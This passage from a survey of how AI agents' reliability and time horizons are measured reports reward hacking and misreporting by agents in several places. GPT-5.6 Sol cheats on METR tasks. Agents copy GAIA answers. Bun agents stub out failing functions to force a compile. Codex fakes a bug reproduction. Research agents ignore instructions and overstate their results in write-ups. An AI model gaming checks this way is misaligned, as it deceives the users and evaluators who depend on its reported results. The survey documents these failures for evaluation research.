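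Estimates of the 80% horizon vary more between methods than estimates of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, Barry's alternative curves gave 50% horizons that varied by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that varied by a factor of two. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found a much larger gap between two definitions of the 80% horizon. One requires an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length, and the other requires it on a random task of that length. Random tasks include some very hard ones, so the second horizon is much shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated about 21 minutes by the first definition and 0.8 minutes by the second. METR's estimate was 15 minutes.

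Moss first argued that METR's method measures something close to the first definition. Kwa and Barry replied that it is closer to the second, because METR fits its curve to both easy and hard tasks of a given length. Moss withdrew the claim but doubted that METR's figure matched either definition. Barry's model, which uses the second definition, gave recent leading AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, whereas Moss's were several times shorter. One likely reason is that Moss's model treats researchers' guesses at task lengths as exact, so it counts errors in the guesses as differences in difficulty.

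The second definition is the relevant one for a user who can't tell hard tasks from easy ones. Analysts who accept it still disagree by more than a factor of ten about the 80% horizons of recent models, so the 99% horizon probably can't be determined from these data.

### When the suite runs out

A task suite can measure a model's time horizon only if it has enough tasks that the model fails. In November 2025, METR estimated the limit of its older suite by constructing a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. This agent's time horizon was about ten hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes with problematic tasks excluded. These estimates err on the high side because the composite included each agent's lucky runs.

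METR enlarged the suite in January, but its February progress report already described the new version as nearly saturated. The warning about measurements above 16 hours followed in May. With so few failures left, small decisions about how to score a run began to matter a great deal.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated in June, is the clearest example. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent set-up. The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts the runs in which the model cheated:

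| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The gap between the first and last rows is about 4.6 doublings, or more than 16 months of progress at the current pace. How cheating runs were counted made far less difference seven months earlier, when treating them as successes lengthened GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by only about 40%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

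The usual rule, which counts cheating runs as failures, is the right one for someone deciding whether to leave the agent alone, because work obtained by cheating is not acceptable. The rule may still underestimate capability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the cheating runs avoids that problem but removed all the data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

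METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models on software and research tasks. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well have been correct, but the trend can't help an evaluator find a model that departs from it. If the other benchmarks were saturated too, their scores would have looked much the same even if there had been a real jump.

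### Which sudden changes would show up

A large, general jump would be visible as long as the suite had enough hard tasks. Kwa puts the usual uncertainty at about a factor of two in each direction, and somewhat less when comparing two models on the same tasks. A model with ten times its predecessor's horizon would have stood out when the best horizons were around an hour, but by the spring of 2026 the suite could no longer have measured such a jump. Kinniment and colleagues included much longer tasks in November's update, which should make a jump of that size detectable again for now.

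Changes in the pace of progress are harder to establish. Moss fitted four growth curves to the data available in February 2026, including a steady exponential, an accelerating curve and one that levels off, and all four matched the data about equally well. The steady exponential gave an average date of September 2028 for a one-month horizon, and the accelerating curve gave November 2027.

A sudden change in one kind of task would barely show in the average. Analysts could look for it in METR's published task-by-task results, where a success rate that goes from zero to 100% between two models is easy to see. But about 85% of the tasks are private, so it is harder for outsiders to tell what sort of job has become possible. There are also only a handful of tasks of each kind, too few to show whether the change would carry over to similar work elsewhere.

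The main chart could even show a decline in ability when an agent had become more reliable on short tasks and stayed the same on long ones. Barry took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A logistic curve gives failure on a very easy task an extremely low probability unless its slope is shallow, so removing those failures let the fitted curve become steeper. The drop was substantial only for Opus 4.6, probably because its horizon was closest to the limit of the task suite.

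## Repeated-run tests: does the agent succeed every time?

A time horizon averages over many different tasks, so it doesn't show whether an agent will do one particular job correctly every time. Giving the agent the same job repeatedly tests this more directly. When METR repeats a task, the runs usually all succeed or all fail, but METR uses them mainly to estimate horizons. Other researchers have measured consistency itself.

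### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

The usual benchmark score is pass@1, the average chance of success in one attempt. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k is *p*ᵏ. Evaluators average these values over the tasks in a suite.

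Nobody knows *p*, so evaluators estimate both measures from a number of attempts *n*, of which *c* succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k and gave unbiased estimates for each task:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* of the *n* attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds in two of four attempts. Of the six possible pairs of attempts, one has two successes and one has two failures, so pass^2 is 1/6 and pass@2 is 5/6. Squaring the observed success rate would give 1/4 for pass^2, and it overestimates pass^2 on average.

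Suppose the agent has two tasks and succeeds in two of four attempts at each. After an update, it succeeds in all four attempts at the first task and none at the second.

| | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 50% | 83% | 17% |
| After the update | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The average is the same, but pass@2 has fallen and pass^2 has tripled. A user who can spot failures and rerun them would prefer the old version, while one who wants to hand over the first task and stop checking it would prefer the new one.

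### τ-bench, then and now

Yao and colleagues' benchmark simulates customer service for an online shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow a written company policy while it looks up and changes records. A run succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent has told the customer everything necessary.

On the 115 retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. This became a standard example of unreliable agents. Yet an agent with a 61% chance of success on every task would have a pass^8 of about 2%, so GPT-4o must have been fairly dependable on a sizeable group of tasks, even in 2024.

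The gap between single and repeated success remains in current models, as Astra 6.2's results on the much harder tasks of CoworkerBench showed.

The most recent τ-bench results come from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, who used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times and scored its consistency as (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the observed success rate. A task scores 1 if all five runs have the same outcome, 0.36 if one differs, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 60.3% and an average consistency of 0.795 for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that is no longer a leading one. GPT-5.2 must therefore have passed all five runs on between 35% and 54% of the tasks.

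### The Princeton reliability score

Repeating a task is only one part of Rabanser and colleagues' study. From aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, they took four dimensions of reliability:

- Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way each time.
- Robustness is whether it copes with changed conditions.
- Predictability is whether it can tell when it is likely to fail.
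- Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

They divided these into twelve metrics and tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Besides τ-bench, they used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning.

To test robustness, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction. In separate runs, they injected faults such as failed logins and broken tool calls with a probability of 20%. Agents coped much better with the faults than with the paraphrases. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy when tools failed. Only two did so when the instructions were reworded, and the worst agent lost about a third of its accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that on open-ended questions, a slightly different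 reading can lead an agent to run an entirely different search.

Overall reliability, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness, rose far more slowly than accuracy over the 24 months. On GAIA, accuracy ranged from 13% to 79% across the 15 agents, but overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.85. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that the newest models in the study were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors. Their reliability improved slightly on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

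However, this score does not measure the chance that an agent completes a task. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separated it from accuracy, so an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. On GAIA, the least accurate agent had the same outcome consistency as the most accurate one, 0.84. If an agent goes from failing a task five times out of five to passing it five times out of five, its consistency on that task is 1 before and after, and lower in between. The score can therefore stay flat while many tasks become safe to delegate. Robustness to faults was also close to its maximum for most models, which left little room for improvement. The score's slow rise shows that agents still behave erratically on tasks they haven't mastered, but it is weak evidence that the number of mastered tasks is growing slowly.

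The first version of the study used a faulty formula that gave a task zero for consistency unless all its runs agreed. The resulting score happened to be easy to understand, because it was the share of tasks with the same outcome every time. In *New Paper*, a blog post about that version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give a range of 30% to 75% for this share.

The post also considers the objection that reliability will stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. It argues that unsupervised, high-stakes work would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and that agents based on language models are probably not on course for that. It predicts that each tenfold cut in the failure rate will be about as hard as the last. Even so, at the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November, going from 90% to 99.9% on tasks of a fixed length would take only about two years on the half-life model, and two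 and a half with GPT-5's logistic slope. But nobody has measured whether either curve holds at such high success rates.

### Does consistency fall as tasks get longer?

The tasks in τ-bench would take a person only minutes. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tests ten open models, from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to Kimi K2.5 with a trillion, on 396 new tasks. The tasks are split into four groups by length, with equal numbers in software engineering, web research and document processing. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two set-ups, a standard loop and one with a notepad for saving observations, and the runs totalled 23,392. The table shows results for the standard loop, averaged over all ten models. Partial credit is the weighted share of subtasks that the agent completed.

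| | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct runs | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| Partial credit, software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Partial credit, web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Partial credit, documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Task length mattered a great deal in software but hardly at all in document processing. One reason is that the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how much an agent has to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

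Khanal and colleagues define a "reliability decay curve" as pass^k at each task length, but they report only single-attempt success rates, which aren't enough to determine how consistency changes as tasks get longer. DeepSeek V3, for example, succeeded in 79.8% of runs on the longest tasks. If its attempts at each task were independent, its pass^3 could range from 51%, if its chance of success was the same on every task, to 80%, if it always passed some tasks and always failed the rest.

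Their measure of variance is also inconclusive, because it mostly reflects average success rates. It divides the variance of results on tasks over 30 minutes by the variance on shorter ones. The ratio was about 2.4 to 2.6 for the four strongest models and below 1.3 for the rest, and Khanal and colleagues interpret a high ratio as a sign of capability. But the variance of a pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when the success rate *p* is 50%. Qwen3 32B's success rate fell from 72.7% on the shorter tasks to 48.8% on the longer ones, which by itself raises the variance by a factor of 1.26, the ratio reported for that model.

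The ranking of models changed with task length, though less than the paper suggests. GLM-4.5 Air came first on the shortest tasks with 94.9% and fourth on the longest with 66.7%. But the next three models were within two points of it on the short tasks, well inside the margin of error, and the same four models led at both lengths. The change is clearer for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B, which were about equal on short tasks (74.7% and 75.8%) but 20 points apart on the longest (54.5% and 34.3%), so the short-task scores would not help a user choose between them for long jobs.

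Two other results may help explain why long tasks fail. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of its runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues attribute the increase to errors that lead to more errors, but it also fits Zhao's finding that a long task can be harder from its first steps. On long tasks, the notepad improved none of the ten models and made six of them worse.

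Khanal and colleagues also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress. They flagged a run when the agent's last five tool calls became unusually varied, which at their threshold requires at least four different tools. The strongest models were flagged most often, with DeepSeek V3 flagged in 19% of its longest runs. However, this test could flag an agent that is working sensibly and would miss one stuck repeating the same call. They have not yet compared the flags with hand-labelled runs, so these rates are weak evidence of how often real meltdowns occur.

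### Crossings on single tasks

Following the same task across a series of models makes a threshold crossing easier to see. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, did this with small command-line agents. They trained four versions of the open model Qwen3-8B to imitate about 59,400 recorded runs by a stronger model, cutting the recordings off after roughly 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens, with one cutoff for each version. Each version then attempted every task in the Terminal-Bench suite eight times.

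| Successes out of 8 | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an incompatible Python package, with a hint | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Git workflow task | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Crack the password of an archive | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Modernise a Fortran build | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Build a simple web scraper | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Successes on all tasks together | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |

Between the first version and the third, total successes rose by 42%, and the number of tasks solved in all eight attempts rose from two to six. The number solved at least once rose only from 24 to 29. Most of the gain therefore came from tasks the agent could already do occasionally. On the Python task, the agent went from a lucky success to apparently dependable performance. On the archive task, it went from never succeeding to succeeding about half the time.

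The crossings also happened in different versions. The second version was reliable on the web scraper, but the third was unreliable again. Results on the Fortran build improved only in the last version, probably because it was better at recovering from mistakes. The agent can complete that task only by repairing the build after it fails.

From the third version to the fourth, 11 tasks improved, 13 got worse and 10 stayed the same. The model gained 18 successes and lost 19, so the total hardly changed. Dang and colleagues conclude that longer training examples moved reliability from some tasks to others, but much of this movement could be luck. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that the per-task differences between two equally good models would add up to more than 30 successes, compared with the 37 observed. Dang and colleagues themselves warn against interpreting a change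 of one or two successes on a task.

The largest changes are harder to explain by chance. If the first and third versions were equally good at the Python task, a gap at least as wide as two successes against eight would occur less than 1% of the time. On the archive task, the first two versions failed all 16 of their combined attempts, while the last two succeeded in nine of 16. But the published margins of error cover repeated evaluations, not repeated training, so a second training run with the same data might cross the threshold on different tasks.

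In the same study, pass@k and pass^k rank two agents differently. Dang and colleagues trained the 8,000-token version further on longer recordings, keeping either the most likely 75% of continuations or the least likely 75%, by the model's own probabilities. Keeping the most likely continuations produced an agent that solved 26 tasks at least once and seven in all eight attempts. Keeping the least likely produced one that solved 30 tasks at least once but only four in all eight attempts. Which training method is better depends on whether someone will check the results.

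### What repetition cannot show

Repeated runs reveal failures that happen by chance, but not a mistake that the scoring program accepts every time. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent in τ-bench could process a customer's return without asking for confirmation, which breaks the policy, and still count as successful. If it always did this, its pass^8 score would be perfect.

Repeated runs can also make a cheating agent look more trustworthy, because an agent that copies the right answer will get it right every time. Princeton researchers found that agents could reach a file containing GAIA's answers, and that in many cases they went straight to copies of the answers online. The researchers blocked these routes for the final version of the study.

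Consistency under identical conditions may also disappear when the conditions change. τ-bench repeats each task with the same customer and the same request, so only the conversation varies. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions, GPT-5.2 kept 87% of its normal accuracy on the airline tasks, falling from about 60% to 53%. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents, uses τ-trait, an extension of τ-bench that gives the simulated customers different personas and adds telecoms and telehealth. Each such test still covers only the changes that someone thought of in advance.

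Rare disasters are the hardest failures to find by repeating a test. An agent that passes eight runs out of eight could still have a failure rate as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. If an agent deletes a customer's records once in 10,000 jobs, five runs of 26 tasks have about a 1.3% chance of exposing this. Pass^k also counts that deletion the same as a misspelt name. Rabanser and colleagues therefore had an AI judge rate the severity of rule violations, and left safety out of the overall score so that good averages could not hide a rare catastrophe. The judge found violations in about 5% of GPT-5.2's airline tasks. Severe violations were rare among the latest models, but a small test can't establish how rare they are.

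### Can users simply try again?

For much programming work, pass@k is more relevant than pass^k because a user can rerun a failed job, or start ten agents at once and keep the best result. Yao and colleagues note that researchers already use pass@k for tasks with good verification, such as code with automatic tests.

How much retrying helps depends on how well the user can recognise success. Suppose a check accepts every correct result and a share *f* of wrong ones, and the agent retries until the check accepts something. If attempts are independent, the accepted result is correct with probability

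*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With a perfect check, *f* is zero and the accepted result is always right. If an agent has a 61% success rate, its accepted results are correct 94% of the time when the check lets through one wrong result in ten, and 76% of the time when it lets through half. On a task where the agent succeeds only 10% of the time, accepted results are correct 53% of the time, even with the check that lets through one wrong result in ten. Retrying adds most where the agent was already fairly good, and on hard tasks it produces many wrong answers that pass the check.

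A user who can't check the results might ask the agent which of its attempts to trust. Rabanser and colleagues tested this approach by having agents rate their confidence after each task. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 rated a random success above a random failure about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most other models did no better than chance on these tasks, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had some ability to identify their failures.

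Another option, when answers are short enough to compare, is to take a majority vote among several attempts. If attempts are independent and all wrong attempts give the same answer, a vote among five raises a 70% success rate to 84% but lowers a 40% rate to 32%. Voting works better when wrong answers differ, but it is no better than a single attempt when every run makes the same mistake.

Retrying also makes sense only if a failed attempt does no harm. A user can throw away a program that doesn't work, but a wrong refund or a misleading email affects the customer as soon as it is sent. For jobs like these, the agent needs to get it right the first time.

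## Case reports: single long projects and users' accounts of a sudden change

Evaluators can run a task eight times when it takes minutes, but few can afford to repeat a project that lasts weeks and costs tens of thousands of dollars. Most evidence about such projects therefore comes from case reports, in which someone describes a single attempt or their own experience with agents.

A truthful case report shows that a result is possible with a particular model, set-up and amount of human help. It is very weak evidence of how often the same attempt would succeed, because people rarely publish their failures. If 50 teams try an ambitious project with agents and each has a 5% chance of success, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds, and readers will see two or three impressive reports on average. Five teams with a 50% chance each would produce the same average. Even a success known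 to be the only attempt anyone made is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 5%. A failed attempt is no more conclusive, since a larger budget or better instructions might have changed the result.

### Did coding agents suddenly start working in December 2025?

The best-known account of a sudden change comes from Andrej Karpathy, who formerly worked on AI at Tesla and OpenAI. He was sceptical of agents in October 2025, but by January he had concluded that they crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December, the news site The Decoder reported. In a February post that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". In one example, an agent built a dashboard for analysing video in 30 minutes from a plain-English request. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says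 programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, Karpathy thought the job would have taken a whole weekend three months earlier.

Other users date the change differently. *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, describes two big improvements, one in the summer of 2025 and another in December and January. Its author estimates that agents helped with 20% of the coding effort in August and about 60% after the second improvement. Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a gradual increase in agent use, which was already heavy by mid-to-late 2025.

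Karpathy's date fits the release calendar. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December. But METR's tests show only a modest gain. On its January task suite, the 50% horizon grew by about half from GPT-5, released in August, to Opus 4.5, which is roughly the pace of the trend since 2019. If Opus 4.5's success rate fell with task length at the same slope as GPT-5's, success on one-hour tasks would have risen from about 74% to 80%. The much larger measured gain came with Opus 4.6 in February, after Karpathy had first reported the change.

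A real jump in ability is still possible, because an average over varied tasks could hide one. The best evidence for a jump comes from Carlini, an Anthropic researcher who tried the same project on successive Claude models. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. This is better evidence than a general impression because the task stayed the same. However, each milestone is all-or-nothing, and Carlini does not say whether every model had the same tests and tools.

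Steady gains could also have carried agents past the success rate at which a user starts delegating. Someone willing to delegate one-hour jobs at a 75% success rate would have started sometime between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, even though the average rose by only six points. This threshold depends on a user's work and tolerance for errors, which would explain why users disagree about the date. Infrequent testing makes the change look sharper. A programmer who gave up on agents in the summer and tried again over the winter holidays would have seen several months of progress at once.

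Better tools probably contributed too. Carlini points out that products such as Claude Code normally stop and wait for the user after doing part of a long job. A few lines of code that restarted the agent after each session were enough to keep it working. Users typically got new models and new versions of these tools together, so separating the two effects would require running the old models in the new tools.

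Some people may have come to believe that agents had changed because others were saying so. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that when the coding company Cursor announced in January that its agents had built a web browser, the post got over six million views. Later accounts are therefore not independent of earlier ones. But the spread of this belief can't explain why Carlini's compiler worked.

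The most likely explanation is that steady gains, two new models within a few weeks and better tools together carried many programmers past their thresholds at about the same time. The evidence for a break in the underlying ability is weak, though it is stronger for building software to a very precise specification. Cotra judged in March that agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on that kind of work, far beyond METR's estimate for its own, less precisely specified tasks.

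### Four large software projects

Cotra's examples included Carlini's compiler and Cursor's browser. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) is an interview with the engineer behind the browser. Later in the year, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) described moving Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a similar move for the software that runs GitHub's Copilot agent.

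| Project | Lines of code | Time | AI cost | Human work after the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 100,000 | 2 weeks | just under $20,000 | Improved the tests and the agents' set-up |
| Web browser | over 1 million | a few weeks, with runs of up to about a week | trillions of tokens | None during a run |
| Bun | about 780,000 | 11 days | about $165,000 | Watched the agents and changed their instructions |
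| GitHub Copilot | over 800,000 | 14.5 weeks | about $120,000 | Reviewed the code |

Sixteen agents built Carlini's compiler, working in parallel without internet access over nearly 2,000 sessions. No one approved their steps, but Carlini put most of his effort into designing tests to keep them on track. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks. All 16 agents then got stuck on the same bugs in the Linux kernel. To let each agent look for faults in different files, Carlini compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only the remaining files with the new one.

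The C compiler passed 99% of most compiler test suites. But it still used GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC compiled with all optimisation switched off. Carlini tried hard to get the agents to fix several such limitations, but only partly succeeded.

Cursor's browser had less supervision. Wilson Lin, the engineer in charge, told Willison that once a run began, people could stop it but not steer it. At the peak, about 2,000 agents worked at once. In a demonstration, the browser loaded Wikipedia and CNN slowly but usably. However, one agent had switched off JavaScript, which most modern sites need, because the browser's JavaScript engine was unfinished. Agents had also imported outside libraries for jobs that Lin thought they should perhaps have done themselves, though Lin had never told them how much outside code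 to use.

The browser was a research project that Lin never meant people to use. Its size also makes the achievement look greater than it was. Willison later reported that one talented engineer, working with a single agent, built a good basic page renderer in three days with 20,000 lines of code.

The projects at Bun and GitHub translated existing programs into software for real use. In a February review of Carlini's compiler, quoted by Willison, the compiler expert Chris Lattner expected AI to take over this kind of work. The old program supplies an exact specification, and its tests can check the new one. Bun's tests made over a million checks on most platforms and did not depend on the language Bun was written in.

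Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three of Bun's 1,448 Zig files. Up to 64 agents then worked at once. For every agent that wrote code, at least two others looked for reasons the code was wrong. About two minutes into the full run, the agents began undoing each other's work with commands that reset the shared files. Later, when Sumner told them to make the program compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days and corrected such problems by changing their instructions rather than fixing the code by hand.

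The new version passed every test before Sumner merged it, but the team later found and fixed 19 regressions. Several came from lines that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used an unreleased Anthropic model, so the account is not independent. Willison provided some outside evidence that the new version works when he found signs of it in an ordinary installation of Claude Code, which has used the Rust version since June.

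Sumner estimated that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the work by hand, or around 6,000 hours, which is far beyond any measured time horizon. But the job was closer to thousands of short tasks than to one long one, because it split into 1,448 files, then about 16,000 compiler errors, then a list of failing tests, and a program could check nearly every piece.

GitHub moved more slowly. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) describes how the company gradually replaced the runtime through 128 pull requests (batches of changes submitted for approval) while it kept releasing new versions. Headlines credited the rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens, a story that Jovanović (2026) examines in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration: Hype vs. Reality*. People reviewed the code, but if the 128 pull requests contained all of it,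 they averaged more than 6,000 lines each. Reviewers probably could not read every line closely and must have relied heavily on automated tests.

None of the four projects was completed without supervision. The browser runs had the least supervision, but they did not produce an acceptable browser. The compiler is borderline because no one helped with individual steps, but Carlini repeatedly changed the tests and the set-up in response to the agents' mistakes. Bun and Copilot met the standard for real use, but people were involved throughout. Even so, both were rewrites that people would not have attempted without agents. Toub writes that GitHub could not have afforded such a rewrite before agents, and Sumner writes that the realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs in the old version forever.

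### Research projects judged by experts

Open-ended research lacks most of what helped agents in those projects. It has no old program to copy, and no test suite can separate good ideas from poor ones. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full internet access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

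The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions close to those of the original authors, but dismissed them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished with more than half the model budget unspent.

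The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got a recommendation to accept. The reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. They also ignored explicit instructions, including a strict limit on the paper's length.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and nearly all of the same failures occurred, which makes a faulty set-up a less likely explanation. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Blind review would have removed that bias but made the results depend much more on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many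 AI-written papers to blind review and report only the acceptances.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, used a numerical target instead. They asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Neither had seen the human method. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. A manager who read only the agents' write-ups would have thought the project had gone much better than it had.

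Two papers and one training method are a small sample, and developers have released stronger models since. The trials still fit METR's finding that good results on software tasks don't guarantee good research judgment. They also suggest that a company could safely delegate the engineering in a research project well before it could delegate the whole project.

### Smooth averages from abrupt breakthroughs

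Agents make better use of long runs when something keeps scoring their work. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) ran five models on 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, mathematics and games. Human experts had needed 57 hours per task on average. Each model had three 12-hour runs at each task, and could submit its work during a run to get scores or other feedback from a hidden judge. After *t* hours, the best score so far, averaged over all the tasks, closely followed the curve

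*S*(*t*) = *S*ₘₐₓ / (1 + (*t*ₘᵢd/*t*)^*β*),

where *S*ₘₐₓ is the ceiling, *t*ₘᵢd is the time taken to reach half of it, and *β* sets the steepness. The curve explained at least 99.7% of the variation in each model's average. It fitted almost as well in runs of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks. Researchers could fit it to the first 6.5 hours of the 12-hour runs and predict the rest to within about one point out of 100.

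Progress on single tasks was much less regular. Some scores rose steadily, while others stayed flat for hours and then jumped. The smooth law fit better as the researchers averaged over more tasks, so it describes average progress across tasks rather than progress on each one.

The law could hold even if every task were solved in a single jump. Suppose each task's score stays at zero until a breakthrough and then goes straight to its maximum, and the logarithms of the breakthrough times follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavy tails. The average score then follows the formula exactly. With *t*ₘᵢd at four hours and *β* at 1, the average would reach half its ceiling after four hours and three quarters after 12. *EdgeBench* also plots the best score so far, which can't fall, so the curve doesn't show any later decline in the agent's work.

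These leaps occur within a run, as an agent learns about its task, so they don't by themselves show that new models suddenly gain new abilities. Across models released since September 2025, the speed of this learning doubled about every three months, a little faster than METR's time horizons did.

### Making case studies more trustworthy

*Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (2026) proposes turning case reports into a more disciplined method. In an open-world evaluation, people give an agent a long, messy task in a real setting and study a few runs in detail instead of averaging over many. The essay surveys ten recent examples, including the compiler and the browser, and introduces CRUX, a group of 17 researchers who plan to run such evaluations regularly.

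It argues that benchmarks can mislead in both directions. They can overstate what agents do in practice because they favour tasks that can be specified precisely, marked automatically and trained for. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) makes a similar criticism. On its tests of everyday work at Epoch AI, the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

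Benchmarks can also understate ability because they give agents little time and money. If METR spent as much on each run as Carlini spent on the compiler, six attempts at each of its 228 tasks would cost over $27 million per model. An ability that appears only with a large budget can therefore go unnoticed until someone pays for a single expensive demonstration.

CRUX's first experiment cost much less, about $1,000. An agent built a breathing-exercise app and published it in Apple's App Store almost without human help. According to daily.dev, the agent made two errors. The researchers took the result as an early warning of automated app spam and told Apple before making it public. One success is enough for such a warning, because a spammer can tolerate many failures.

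The essay recommends that evaluators record every human intervention, study the agent's logs, do practice runs and measure the cost. A record of interventions would settle much of the disagreement over how independently a project's agents worked. Evaluators should study the logs because a finished product can be misleading. Luu once received a convincing video of OpenAI's Codex agent apparently reproducing a bug, then discovered that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake it. Practice runs expose faults in the set-up that would otherwise look like faults in the model.

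Following these rules makes a single case more believable, but readers still won't know how many attempts failed unless evaluators announce every attempt in advance and publish its result. CRUX has published at least one clear failure, since the two rejected research papers came from the same project.

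## Field data: how often agents finish real work without help

Company logs cover failures as well as successes, so they can fill part of the gap that case reports leave. But they include only the tasks employees chose to delegate at the time, and the company decides which figures to publish.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

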